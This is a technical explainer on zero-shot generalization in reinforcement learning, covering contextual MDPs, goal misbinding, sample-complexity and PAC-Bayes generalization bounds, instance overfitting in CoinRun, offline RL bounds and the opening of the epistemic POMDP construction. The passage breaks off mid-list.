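# Generalization bounds across contexts and the epistemic POMDP in reinforcement learning

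## What does it mean for an agent to generalize across contexts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers usually train the agent on a limited set of situations, such as a few hundred levels of a video game or a handful of simulated warehouses, and then use it in situations outside that set. An agent generalizes across contexts if it does well in these new situations. A context is a feature of the situation that stays the same for a whole episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish), such as the level, the map, the strength of gravity or an instruction that names a goal.

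Much research in the field never tested this ability. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that work on popular benchmarks such as Atari games evaluated agents in the same environment they had trained in. The policies did badly after small changes to the environment, and often failed when only the random seed was different.

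### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a next state s'. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as Sutton and Barto require in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

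A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total discounted reward that the policy collects in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and J(π) is its expected value. Training searches for a policy with high J(π). In an MDP, the agent needs no memory for this. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) cites the classical result that some policy that takes one fixed action in each state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

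Designers also use reward to tell the agent what they want. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game.

In a simple example, a clerk starts each episode by loading a parcel onto a delivery robot and showing its camera a picture card for the destination: a saucepan for the kitchen, a microscope for the laboratory or a book for the library. The robot drives through the building and knocks at doors. At the correct room, someone takes the parcel, the robot earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. At any other door nothing happens, and the robot can drive on. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the episode ends after 100 steps if the robot has not delivered the parcel. Without discounting, the return is 0.80 if the robot delivers on step 20 and −1 if it never delivers.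 The robot's makers train it on a finite set of cards and buildings, but their customers have other cards and buildings.

### Partial observability and belief

Often the agent cannot see the full state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s', a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s'. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives two reasons an observation may not reveal the state: different states can produce the same sensor reading, and a noisy sensor can produce different readings in the same state.

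Memory now matters, and Spaan shows how much with a two-state problem. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −r. The two states look identical, but the action that gives r is different in each. With r = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the state would get a discounted return of 10. A memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the current observation, gets at best −8 if it always takes the same action, because it moves once and then stays stuck. Choosing at random raises this to 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and get at least 8.

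Storing the whole history soon becomes impractical. The agent can instead keep a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every action and observation by Bayes' rule:

b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) × Σₛ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. Spaan illustrates this with a robot in a circular corridor of 26 positions with three identical doors. The robot's sensor is right 90% of the time. At first every position is equally likely. After the robot moves and detects a door, most of the probability is on the three door positions. After it moves again and detects another door, it can locate itself fairly well from the spacing of the doors. If the agent knows T and O, it can act as well using the belief as it could by remembering the full history.

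### Contextual MDPs

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model for families of related tasks. The motivating example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or device, which the site may not know. Hallak and colleagues defined a contextual MDP as a function that maps each context c to an MDP M(c), with the same states and actions in every context. They argued against making the context part of the state instead. No transition leads from one context to another, so the enlarged state space splits into disconnected parts, and in their view the model generalizes less well.

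Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless took that alternative. They write the state as a pair s = (c, s'), where c stays constant for the episode and s' is the part that changes. (Here the prime marks the changing part of a state and no longer the next state.) Kirk and colleagues build on the same form. For the delivery robot, c is the card and the building, and s' is the robot's position and whether it still has the parcel. Writing the state this way makes the whole family a single MDP and the policy π(a | c, s') a single function, so one can ask what the policy does for a value of c not seen in training. The objection from Hallak and colleagues still partly holds. The parts of the MDP for different contexts do not connect, so experience in one context is evidence about another only if the two share some structure. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct families of contexts in which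 generalization is impossible without strong prior knowledge of the new ones.

So far we have assumed that the agent can observe c. If it cannot, the contextual MDP is a POMDP. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal case in which context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ. An agent that sees the context can always earn 1, but if both contexts are equally common, an agent that does not see it earns 1/2 on average whatever it does. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) makes the same point with simulated robots that sense the positions and speeds of their joints but not the strength of gravity. Strong and weak gravity require different movements, and a policy that reacts only to the current reading cannot produce both. In both examples,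 an agent that cannot observe the context still has a policy that is optimal in expectation, that is, as good as any other it could follow on average over contexts. But it has none that is optimal per context, that is, as good as the best policy for each context separately. If the context is added to the observation, some policy is optimal in both senses. Training may still not find that policy, because an agent with limited training can observe a context without knowing which actions work best in it. This is the idea behind the epistemic POMDP.

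Contexts also differ in what they change. Kirk and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

- **Appearance**, through the observation function: the lighting in the corridor, or the style in which someone drew the card.
- **Dynamics**, through the transition function: wheels that slip on a polished floor.
- **Start state**: where the robot begins and, in simple grid worlds, where the walls and doors are.
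- **Reward**: which room the card names.

Researchers have studied these kinds of variation unevenly. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the start state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward, and 19 the dynamics. None varies the reward alone. This is partly because changing a simulator's appearance or rearranging its objects is easy, whereas a designer who varies the reward must also find a way to tell the agent which reward applies.

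### Goal binding

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a standard way to describe tasks whose goal changes between episodes. *Tactile Pose Estimation and Policy Learning for Unknown Object Manipulation* (2022) applies it to robot manipulation. Each episode starts by drawing a start state and a goal g, and both the policy π(a | s, g) and the reward R(s, g) depend on g. In that setup the agent receives the goal itself, whereas the delivery robot receives only a picture card and has to learn which room the picture indicates.

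Goal binding is the learned mapping from a context c to the goal ĝ(c) that the policy pursues in that context. Misbinding occurs when ĝ(c) differs from g(c), the goal that the context specifies. If the clerk shows a microscope and the robot drives straight to the library and knocks, it has misbound the card. If it sets off for the laboratory and gets stuck on a ramp, it has bound the card correctly but failed to drive there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this distinction between goal failures and capability failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces goal failures to proxy goals, which reward much the same behavior as the intended goal in training but not afterwards. For example, if the kitchen had been the nearest door in every training building, "go to the nearest door" would have been a proxy for "go to the kitchen".

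### The zero-shot test

To measure generalization, an experimenter draws n contexts c₁, …, cₙ at random from a distribution p(c), trains the agent on those alone, then ends the training and records the agent's return on fresh draws from p(c). Kirk and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot policy transfer, "zero-shot" because the agent gets no training in the test contexts. With J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c, two averages matter:

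Training return: (1/n) × Σᵢ J(π, cᵢ)

Expected return on new contexts: J(π) = E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from p(c)

The generalization gap is the training return minus the expected return on new contexts. If the delivery robot averages 0.80 on its training cards and buildings and 0.55 on new ones, the gap is 0.25. Training on more contexts tends to narrow the gap. But a small gap doesn't prove that an agent is good, because a robot that drives around at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent first by its return on the test contexts and using the gap as a supplement.

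Procgen, a widely used suite of video games with machine-generated levels, follows this protocol. The agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full distribution of levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a smaller version in a grid world of four rooms, with 40 starting situations for training and 40 unseen ones for testing. They used two test sets that were new in different ways. One kept the walls and the goal from training and changed only the agent's starting position, so the agent could have reached every test situation during training. The other also changed the walls, which made its situations impossible to reach during training.

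Testing under a changed distribution is a different and usually harder problem. A familiar example is moving a robot from a simulator to a real building. Kirk and colleagues grade such tests by how the new contexts relate to the old. In interpolation, each feature takes values within the range covered in training. In combinatorial interpolation, the agent has met each value but never this combination, as when a robot that saw saucepan cards only in hospitals and microscope cards only in offices gets a saucepan card in an office. In extrapolation, some value lies outside anything in training. Extrapolation is hardest for features without a natural order, such as the picture on a card. A building with six floors is one step beyond a building with five, but a picture of an anchor is not one step beyond a picture of a saucepan. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle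 entirely unseen values correctly. Current work keeps tests within the training distribution separate from tests outside it. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for instance, uses a different set of contexts for each, in addition to the training set.

The problem also changes if the agent may practice in the new context before it is tested. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot that enters a world with unfamiliar friction. In a few-shot test, the robot may try out its gait, adjust its policy and repeat the task. In a zero-shot test it has one chance, though it may still adapt within that single episode. A delivery robot taking a zero-shot test in a new building may therefore knock at the wrong door,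 remember this and try another door in the same episode, but it may not spend a day on trial runs first.

Kirk and colleagues defend the strict version on practical grounds. Even an agent that keeps learning has to be reasonably safe when it is first deployed, and anyone auditing its policy would have to repeat the audit after every update.

### Chance, ignorance and Bayes' rule

A robot in a new building faces two kinds of uncertainty. Someone may step into the corridor and block it, which no amount of training would let it predict with certainty. It may also not know which room an unfamiliar card stands for, although the card has a definite meaning that one more piece of information would reveal. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019)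 contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the second. They add that the difference can be irrelevant to someone who must decide at once. It matters when the agent can wait or look for information, as a robot can by knocking at a second door.

The distinction is less clear than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that machine learning researchers have used "epistemic" for several mathematical quantities, which need not agree.

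For contextual MDPs a Bayesian treatment gives the idea a definite form. A prior P(M) assigns a probability to every environment M that the learner considers possible before training. Training produces data D, the dynamics and rewards in the training contexts, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) × P(M)

The more likely an environment makes the observed data, the more its probability increases. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses this rule for an agent that learns the dynamics of one unknown MDP as it acts. Ghosh and colleagues apply it to generalization, where the posterior represents the learner's remaining uncertainty about contexts outside the training set.

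Suppose there are only two rooms, and that each card has a colored border as well as a picture. The robot considers two rules. Under the picture rule, a saucepan means the kitchen and a microscope means the laboratory. Under the border rule, red means the kitchen and blue means the laboratory. Each rule fixes the reward in every context, so each corresponds to one candidate environment, and the prior gives each a probability of 0.5. If every training card shows a saucepan in red or a microscope in blue, both rules predict the data equally well, and the posterior stays at 0.5 however many cards the robot sees. Then the robot sees a saucepan with a blue border, and the kitchen takes the parcel. If the staff mix up the rooms one time in ten, the picture rule gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 and the border rule gave it 0.1, so the posterior for the picture rule rises to 0.9. A second such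 card raises it to about 0.99.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return under the posterior. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that this optimality is relative to the learner's beliefs and does not imply that those beliefs are accurate. If the prior had assigned the picture rule a probability of zero, that probability would have stayed at zero however many blue saucepans appeared.

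## How many training contexts does it take to guarantee good return on new ones?

Suppose the delivery robot averages 0.80 on its training cards and buildings. It may have learned the task or picked up habits that work only there. Learning theory gives an upper bound on how much of the 0.80 can come from such habits. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training contexts, and grows with the range of policies that training could have produced.

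### From one policy to many

Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let an experimenter draw n contexts independently from p(c). Take first a policy π that someone chose before seeing those contexts. One episode in each context gives n independent returns with expected value J(π). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that their average misses J(π) by t or more:

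P(|average − J(π)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error we are willing to accept, and solving for t gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|average − J(π)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For δ = 0.05 and n = 200, the right-hand side is about 0.10.

Training, however, chooses a policy after comparing many on the same contexts, and it favors those that did well, some of them by luck. A single fair coin is unlikely to land heads ten times in a row, but if 1,000 fair coins are flipped ten times each, on average about one will land heads every time.

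The union bound corrects for this. Suppose training chooses among K policies. Allow each one a failure risk of δ/K. The chance that the guarantee fails for at least one of them is then at most the sum of the K risks, which is δ. Putting δ/K in place of δ gives a bound that holds for all K policies at once, and so for whichever one training selects:

gap ≤ √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, set out both steps for reinforcement learning. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives these limits on the gap:

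| Policies that training chooses among | n = 200 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| One million | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Every setting of a network with a million 32-bit weights | 235 | 33 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of policies because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. At n = 200, going from a million policies to a trillion raises the limit only from 0.21 to 0.28. Halving the limit takes four times as many contexts. These figures assume that returns span a range of 1. The limit scales with that range, so every entry doubles for the delivery robot, whose return runs from −1 to nearly 1.

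A limit on the gap also limits how far the selected policy can be below the best one. Suppose every policy's training average is within g of its expected return on new contexts, and training picks the policy with the highest average. The selected policy's expected return is at most g below its training average. That average is at least as high as the training average of the policy with the highest expected return, which is at most g below that policy's expected return. The selected policy's expected return is therefore at most 2g below that of the best of the K policies.

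The bound in the last row of the table is 235, which is vacuous because a gap between returns in [0,1] can never exceed 1. The bound is this large because a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 22 million. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion training contexts.

### Counting behaviors instead of settings

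Most of those settings differ in ways that hardly affect what the agent does, so it is better to count two policies as one if they act almost alike. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) add up the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities at each state and time step, and define the distance between the policies as the largest of these sums. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is within ε of at least one of them.

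The union bound then applies to this finite set. In an episode of H steps with a total reward of at most 1, two policies within ε of each other have returns that differ by at most Hε. Rounding a policy to the nearest one in the set therefore changes both its training average and its expected return by at most Hε, so the bound for the whole class is the union bound with K = N(ε), plus 2Hε. Choosing ε = 1/(Hn) reduces the added term to 2/n, which is negligible.

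Ye and colleagues proved a theorem that applies this idea to a complete learning algorithm. A supervised learner can compute the error of any candidate rule on its stored examples, but a reinforcement learner has to act to find out a policy's return. Their algorithm keeps a model of each training MDP, built from counts of what happened after each action. In each round, it adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, selects the policy with the highest average value, bonus included, over all the training MDPs, and runs that policy for one episode in each. After many rounds, it returns one of the selected policies at random.

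By their Theorem 5.1, the result is within ε of optimal in expectation, with probability at least 2/3, if the number of sampled MDPs is about

n ≈ ln N(ε/(12H)) / ε²

up to a constant factor. Repeating the procedure raises the probability of success as high as one likes. The algorithm also needs a number of episodes in each MDP that grows with the numbers of states, actions and steps. The rate in n is the one that supervised learning achieves, where the logarithm of the number of candidate rules takes the place of ln N. In this sense generalizing over contexts is no harder than generalizing over photographs, as long as the comparison is with the best single policy on average. Being optimal per context is another matter, and Ye and colleagues prove that it can be impossible without practice in the new context.

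For a class that contains every possible table of action probabilities, ln N, the log of the covering number, is roughly the number of steps times states times actions. For a network with d parameters whose behavior changes smoothly with them, it is roughly d. Using the covering number therefore avoids the waste of counting 32 bits per weight, but a million-parameter network still seems to need on the order of a million contexts or more.

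If the robot's observation includes the card that cues its goal, each combination of card and position is a separate state. A robot that could learn any table would then need more training contexts than there are cards, so it would have seen nearly all of them anyway. The theorem guarantees good return on new cards only if the policy class links what the robot does for one card to what it does for others.

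### Drawing the chance events in advance

Wang and colleagues explain why classical results from supervised learning do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning. A supervised learner tries different rules on the same examples, but a reinforcement learning policy helps generate its own data, so each update changes the distribution of episodes.

Their solution is to separate chance from choice. Before the episode starts, draw all the random numbers it will need, ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_T. The first determines the starting state, and from then on

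s_{t+1} = T(s_t, π(s_t), ξ_t)

where T is now a deterministic function. For the robot, this is like writing down before it sets off that someone will block the east corridor at step 12. Whether this matters depends on where the robot has gone by then, but the list itself does not depend on the policy. The trajectory is a deterministic function of the policy and the noise, and n training episodes are n independent draws of noise from a distribution that never changes. If ξ₀ also selects the context, a new context is just another draw.

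The trick works even when the states are discrete. Adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each state's probability, then moving to the state with the largest sum, selects each state with exactly the right probability.

With the distribution fixed, Wang and colleagues can apply a standard measure called Rademacher complexity. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, to each training episode, and look for the policy whose returns best match the signs, high where the sign is plus and low where it is minus:

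Rad = E[ max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ R(ξᵢ; π) ]

A policy class that can match arbitrary signs can memorize arbitrary episodes, so a good training return from it is weak evidence of good return on new contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training contexts, the gap between training return and expected return on new contexts is at most Rad, the Rademacher complexity of the class, plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n).

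To compute Rad, they assume that the dynamics, the rewards and the policy are all smooth, meaning that small changes in the input cause proportionally small changes in the output. For a policy with m parameters of bounded size, Rad is then of order β√(m/n), where β measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can affect the return. Such changes compound because a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, which leads to another different action. If every step amplifies the difference and rewards are not heavily discounted, β grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

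In simulations with 128 training and 128 test episodes, the measured gap rose from 0.20 with 65,600 parameters to 0.42 with 1.1 million. The number of parameters grew about seventeenfold, so a √m law would have allowed the gap to quadruple, but it only doubled. Wang and colleagues concede that their bound does not explain why very large networks often generalize well. The smoothness argument also does not cover MDPs with discrete states, where a tiny change in probability can send the agent to an entirely different state.

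They also bound what they call external error, which arises when the test environment differs systematically from training. Changes to the dynamics widened the gap far more than changes to the starting state in their simulations, because they apply at every step rather than only at the start. The gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 as the change in the starting state grew from 1 to 1,000 units, but rose from 11 to 73,300 when the change to the dynamics grew by the same amount. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to agents that act on camera images and face distractions at test time, such as a new background. The most important term in its bound is how far the distraction shifts the agent's internal representation of the image.

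### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds above charge for every policy that training could have produced. PAC-Bayes bounds charge for how far training actually moved. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to an agent that draws its parameters from a distribution Q at the start of an episode, for example a trained network with some noise added to its weights. Let P be another distribution over parameters, one that the experimenter fixed before seeing the training contexts. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

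expected return of Q ≥ training return of Q − 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

The first term on the right is the randomized agent's return in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as Q concentrates on parameters to which P gave little probability. The term ln(2n/δ) grows as the required confidence rises. Dividing the sum of these two terms by n − 1 makes the penalty smaller when there are more training contexts. At n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and returns in [0,1], the bound is about 0.12 below the training return for a divergence of 5 and about 0.90 below it for a divergence of 1,000.

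If P spreads its probability evenly over K policies and Q puts all of its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln K, and the bound matches the union bound up to constants. It is tighter than the union bound when many neighboring parameter settings all do well, because Q can then stay broad, which lowers the divergence. Adding more noise to the weights also lowers the divergence but usually lowers the training return too, so the experimenter has to balance the two.

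*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) explains that P is called the "prior" only because it may not depend on the data used for the bound, and Q the "posterior" only because it may. They are not the prior and posterior over MDPs that a Bayesian learner would use. Q need not come from Bayes' rule, and the guarantee holds even when P is poor, though it is then weak.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PAC-Bayes bounds were substantially tighter in one-step experiments than bounds that hold uniformly over a whole policy class. PAC-Bayes bounds help most when the class is large but its good policies lie close together. The survey also notes that the basic inequality requires bounded losses and independent data, and typical reinforcement learning violates both. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni,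 Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the independence requirement by accounting for how quickly the influence of earlier states fades. Its bound is non-vacuous for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used deep learning algorithm. This addresses dependence between successive steps, which is a separate problem from having too few contexts.

### Recognizing the level

*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) describes what an agent does when it fits its training contexts too closely, which none of these bounds covers. The paper considers video games with a finite set of training levels. It calls each level an instance and defines it as a deterministic function from sequences of actions to states, observations and rewards. If the agent repeats the same actions on the same level, it gets exactly the same result, including events that would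 be random on a fresh level.

If a policy is fixed in advance, its average return over the training instances is an unbiased estimate of its true value. The estimate is generally biased once the policy has been trained on those instances. The best policy for a finite set of instances uses the history to identify the current level, then plays the best sequence of actions for that level. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speedrunning, in which a player who has memorized a level takes running jumps without needing to see where they land. Caution is sensible on a new level, but it reduces reward on the training levels.

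A small example shows how large the loss can be. An agent repeatedly chooses among 50 actions. On a new instance, the first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others does so with probability 0.1, so the best policy always takes the first action and averages 0.6 per choice. Now suppose the agent trains on a single instance, where every reward is already fixed. At least one action is rewarded at almost every step, so an agent that memorizes the rewarded actions can average about 0.998 per choice. If it picks at random among the rewarded actions and then replays those choices on a new instance, it averages about 0.16.

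An agent can recognize a level by its appearance, such as the background theme, or by its events, such as meeting two enemies before the first platform when this happens in no other training level. Hiding the background removes only the visual clue. Clues from events are harder to remove when the agent cannot see the full state, because it needs its memory of the episode to work out where things are and can use the same memory to identify the level.

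Bertran and colleagues connect this to the generalization gap through mutual information, which measures how much the learned policy reveals about the set of training levels. For returns that span a range C,

average gap ≤ √( 2C² × MI(training levels; policy) / n )

The average is over possible draws of the training set. They write the inequality for the average size of the gap, but it can hold only for the signed average, in which positive and negative gaps cancel. A policy fixed in advance retains no information about the training levels, so the bound is zero, but its average return on those levels still differs from its true value by chance. With C = 1 and 500 levels, the signed average gap is at most 0.06 for a policy that retains 1 nat of information (about 1.4 bits) and at most 0.20 for one that retains 10 nats.

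This suggests training agents so that recognizing a level earns them less reward. Bertran and colleagues divide the training levels into subsets and give each subset its own policy, built on a shared network that processes the history of the episode. The average of these policies, which they call the consensus policy, collects all the training data and also plays any new level. Each subset's policy learns from this data, with a correction for the difference between that policy and the consensus policy. A trick that works on the levels of only one subset gets little weight in the average, so the agent seldom uses it or earns reward from it.

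They tested the method on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent sees a small image and earns 10 points for reaching a coin at the end of the level. Four agents trained on the same 500 levels for 256 million frames. A fifth trained on an unlimited supply of levels and served as the ideal for comparison.

| Agent | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
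| With a penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| With the penalty and random patches masking the image | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Consensus policy (ten subsets) | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The ideal agent did worse than the baseline on the 500 training levels, as the theory predicts for an agent that has not memorized them. When it completed a training level, it took on average 4.65 steps longer than the baseline to reach the coin, in episodes of about 45 to 50 steps. The consensus policy took 2.73 steps longer. These differences varied a great deal from level to level, but their direction fits the speedrunning account. An otherwise similar ensemble in which each subset's policy gathered its own experience had lower return on new levels.

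By Hoeffding's inequality, with 500 levels and returns between 0 and 10, a policy fixed in advance should have a gap of at most 0.61, and the best of a million such policies a gap of at most 1.3. The baseline's gap was 2.27, so training must have searched a far richer class than a million policies. On new levels, even the consensus policy made up less than half of the difference in return between the baseline and the ideal agent.

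### Learning from recorded data

So far, the agent could practice in its training contexts as much as it liked. Often, though, it has only a log of what someone else did there. This setting is called offline reinforcement learning, and *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for it.

Their first method, pessimistic empirical risk minimization (PERM), estimates what a policy would earn in each training context from that context's data alone. At every step it subtracts a penalty Γ, which is large where the log contains few examples. It then selects the policy with the highest average of these lowered estimates. Ye and colleagues add a bonus for rarely tried actions because their agent can go and try them. An offline agent cannot, so an action that looks good on thin evidence is a risk. With returns scaled to lie in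 [0,1], PERM's loss against the best single policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

7√( 2 ln(6N/δ) / n ) + (2/n) × Σᵢ (total Γ that the best policy would meet in context i)

where N is the covering number at accuracy 1/(Hn). The first term is the price of having sampled only n contexts. The second is the price of incomplete data within them, and it depends only on how well the log covers the situations that the best policy would enter. A million recorded trips through one building cannot reduce the first term, and logs from a million buildings cannot reduce the second if nobody ever took the route that works best.

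The bound's constants are larger than necessary. With a covering number of one million and 10,000 training contexts, the first term alone is 0.43. The bound shows how the error scales, but it is too loose for choosing the number of training contexts.

The second method, pessimistic proximal policy optimization (PPPO), goes through the contexts one at a time. In each it estimates the value of every action pessimistically and shifts the policy toward the better ones. At the end it returns one of the n successive policies at random. With probability at least 2/3, its loss is at most

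10 × [ √(H² ln|A| / n) + (1/n) × Σᵢ (total Γ that the best policy would meet in context i) ]

where |A| is the number of actions. The covering number has gone. One reason is that PPPO settles on each policy before it looks at the next context, which can then serve as a fair test, much as if someone had fixed the policy in advance.

But the bound cannot hold for every family of contexts. Suppose the card comes into view after the robot's first step, and the policy is a table with separate rows for each card. Training on one card doesn't change the rows for any other, so the robot acts at random on a card it has never seen, no matter how many others it has trained on. Yet with ample data for every training card, the second term is close to zero, and the bound would imply that the loss vanishes as n grows. The proof fails where it sums the policy changes across contexts as if the best policy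 visited the same states in all of them. That step is valid when contexts share their dynamics and differ only in reward, but not when the card is part of the state.

Both methods need to know which context each record came from. Wang and colleagues prove that without these labels, pooled data look exactly like data from a single averaged MDP, in which each context counts in proportion to how often its log contains the action in question. They give an example with two equally likely contexts, v and w, and a single choice among three actions:

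| Action | Reward in v | Share of v's data | Reward in w | Share of w's data | True average reward | Average in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | nearly all | −1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | a few cases | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| a₃ | −1 | none | 1 | all | 0 | 1 |

In the pooled data, a₁ and a₃ always gave a reward of 1 and a₂ always gave 0. A learner that trusts these data avoids a₂ and gets an average reward of 0, although a₂ is the best single action and would average 0.5. More data of the same kind would not help, because the people who produced the log knew which context they were in and chose accordingly, and the pooled data do not show this. Context labels would show that nobody tried a₁ in w or a₃ in v. The labels would not by themselves make a₂ look good, because nobody tried a₂ in w either, which would also make PERM's second term large.

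### What the bounds assume

All of these guarantees require bounded or otherwise well-behaved returns and some limit on what the agent can learn, whether a covering number, smoothness, a small divergence or little retained information. Most importantly, they assume that the training contexts are drawn independently from one distribution and that new contexts come from the same one.

Independence is easy to lose without noticing. A developer who pairs 500 cards with 20 buildings has 10,000 training contexts but only 20 independent draws of a building. If most of the variation in return comes from the buildings, n is closer to 20 than to 10,000. For a policy fixed in advance, the Hoeffding limit is then about 0.30 instead of 0.01. Logs from a single customer, or levels that a designer adjusted one after another, have the same problem.

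Drawing from one distribution is the stronger requirement, and both Ye and colleagues and the 2025 team leave relaxing it to future work. If only 5% of the cards in use come from a new source and the rest come from the training distribution, average return falls by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit is low only because the new cards are rare, and the agent could still fail on every one of them.

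To reach contexts outside the distribution, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes instead that rewards and dynamics vary smoothly with the context. Its method uses linear approximations of both around a training context to generate artificial data for nearby contexts, so that one training context can stand in for a neighborhood. The assumption suits quantities such as friction or a parcel's weight, where a small change only slightly alters what the robot should do. It is much less plausible for picture cards, where a few pen strokes can turn a saucepan into a microscope and change which room is correct.

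## Why does training on finitely many contexts make the test partially observable?

The bounds above limit how far return can fall in new contexts when training picks the policy that did best in the training contexts. Ghosh and colleagues question choosing a policy this way. Their example is a robotic zookeeper that must find the otter enclosure in each zoo it visits. It can look through the habitat windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Or it can follow a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the enclosure, which works whenever the robot reads the map correctly.

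In the training zoos, the map is the better guide. The robot sees the same maps repeatedly and can learn to read them all, so the map never fails, while the windows fail 5% of the time. An algorithm that maximizes training return will therefore teach the robot to rely on the map. But the map in a new zoo is unfamiliar. If the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters 80% of the time, compared with 95% if it used the windows. The windows remain the better choice until the robot can read more than 95% of new maps, which may take many more training zoos.

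The new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos, so a change of distribution doesn't explain the result. The result is also consistent with the bounds. The map reader has a generalization gap of 0.20, and the window strategy has a gap of zero. With so few zoos, any valid bound that covers both must allow a gap of at least 0.20, and a bound that loose can't show which of them will do better in new zoos.

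A classifier that labels each photograph once can't gather more information before it answers. If all mistakes are equally bad, it should give the most probable label, however unsure it is. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent that acts over many steps can steer toward situations it understands, and that what happens during the episode can reduce its uncertainty.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the task is a fully observed MDP, and a perfect map reader would need neither memory nor windows. But a robot that has seen only a few maps cannot reliably work out the location from a new one, so the location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability and model it as a POMDP.

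### Constructing the epistemic POMDP

The construction starts with the Bayesian learner described earlier, whose prior P(M) and training data D give it a posterior P(M | D) over environments. The epistemic POMDP is a new decision problem in which each episode runs as follows:

1. Draw an environment M from P(M | D) without telling the agent which one.
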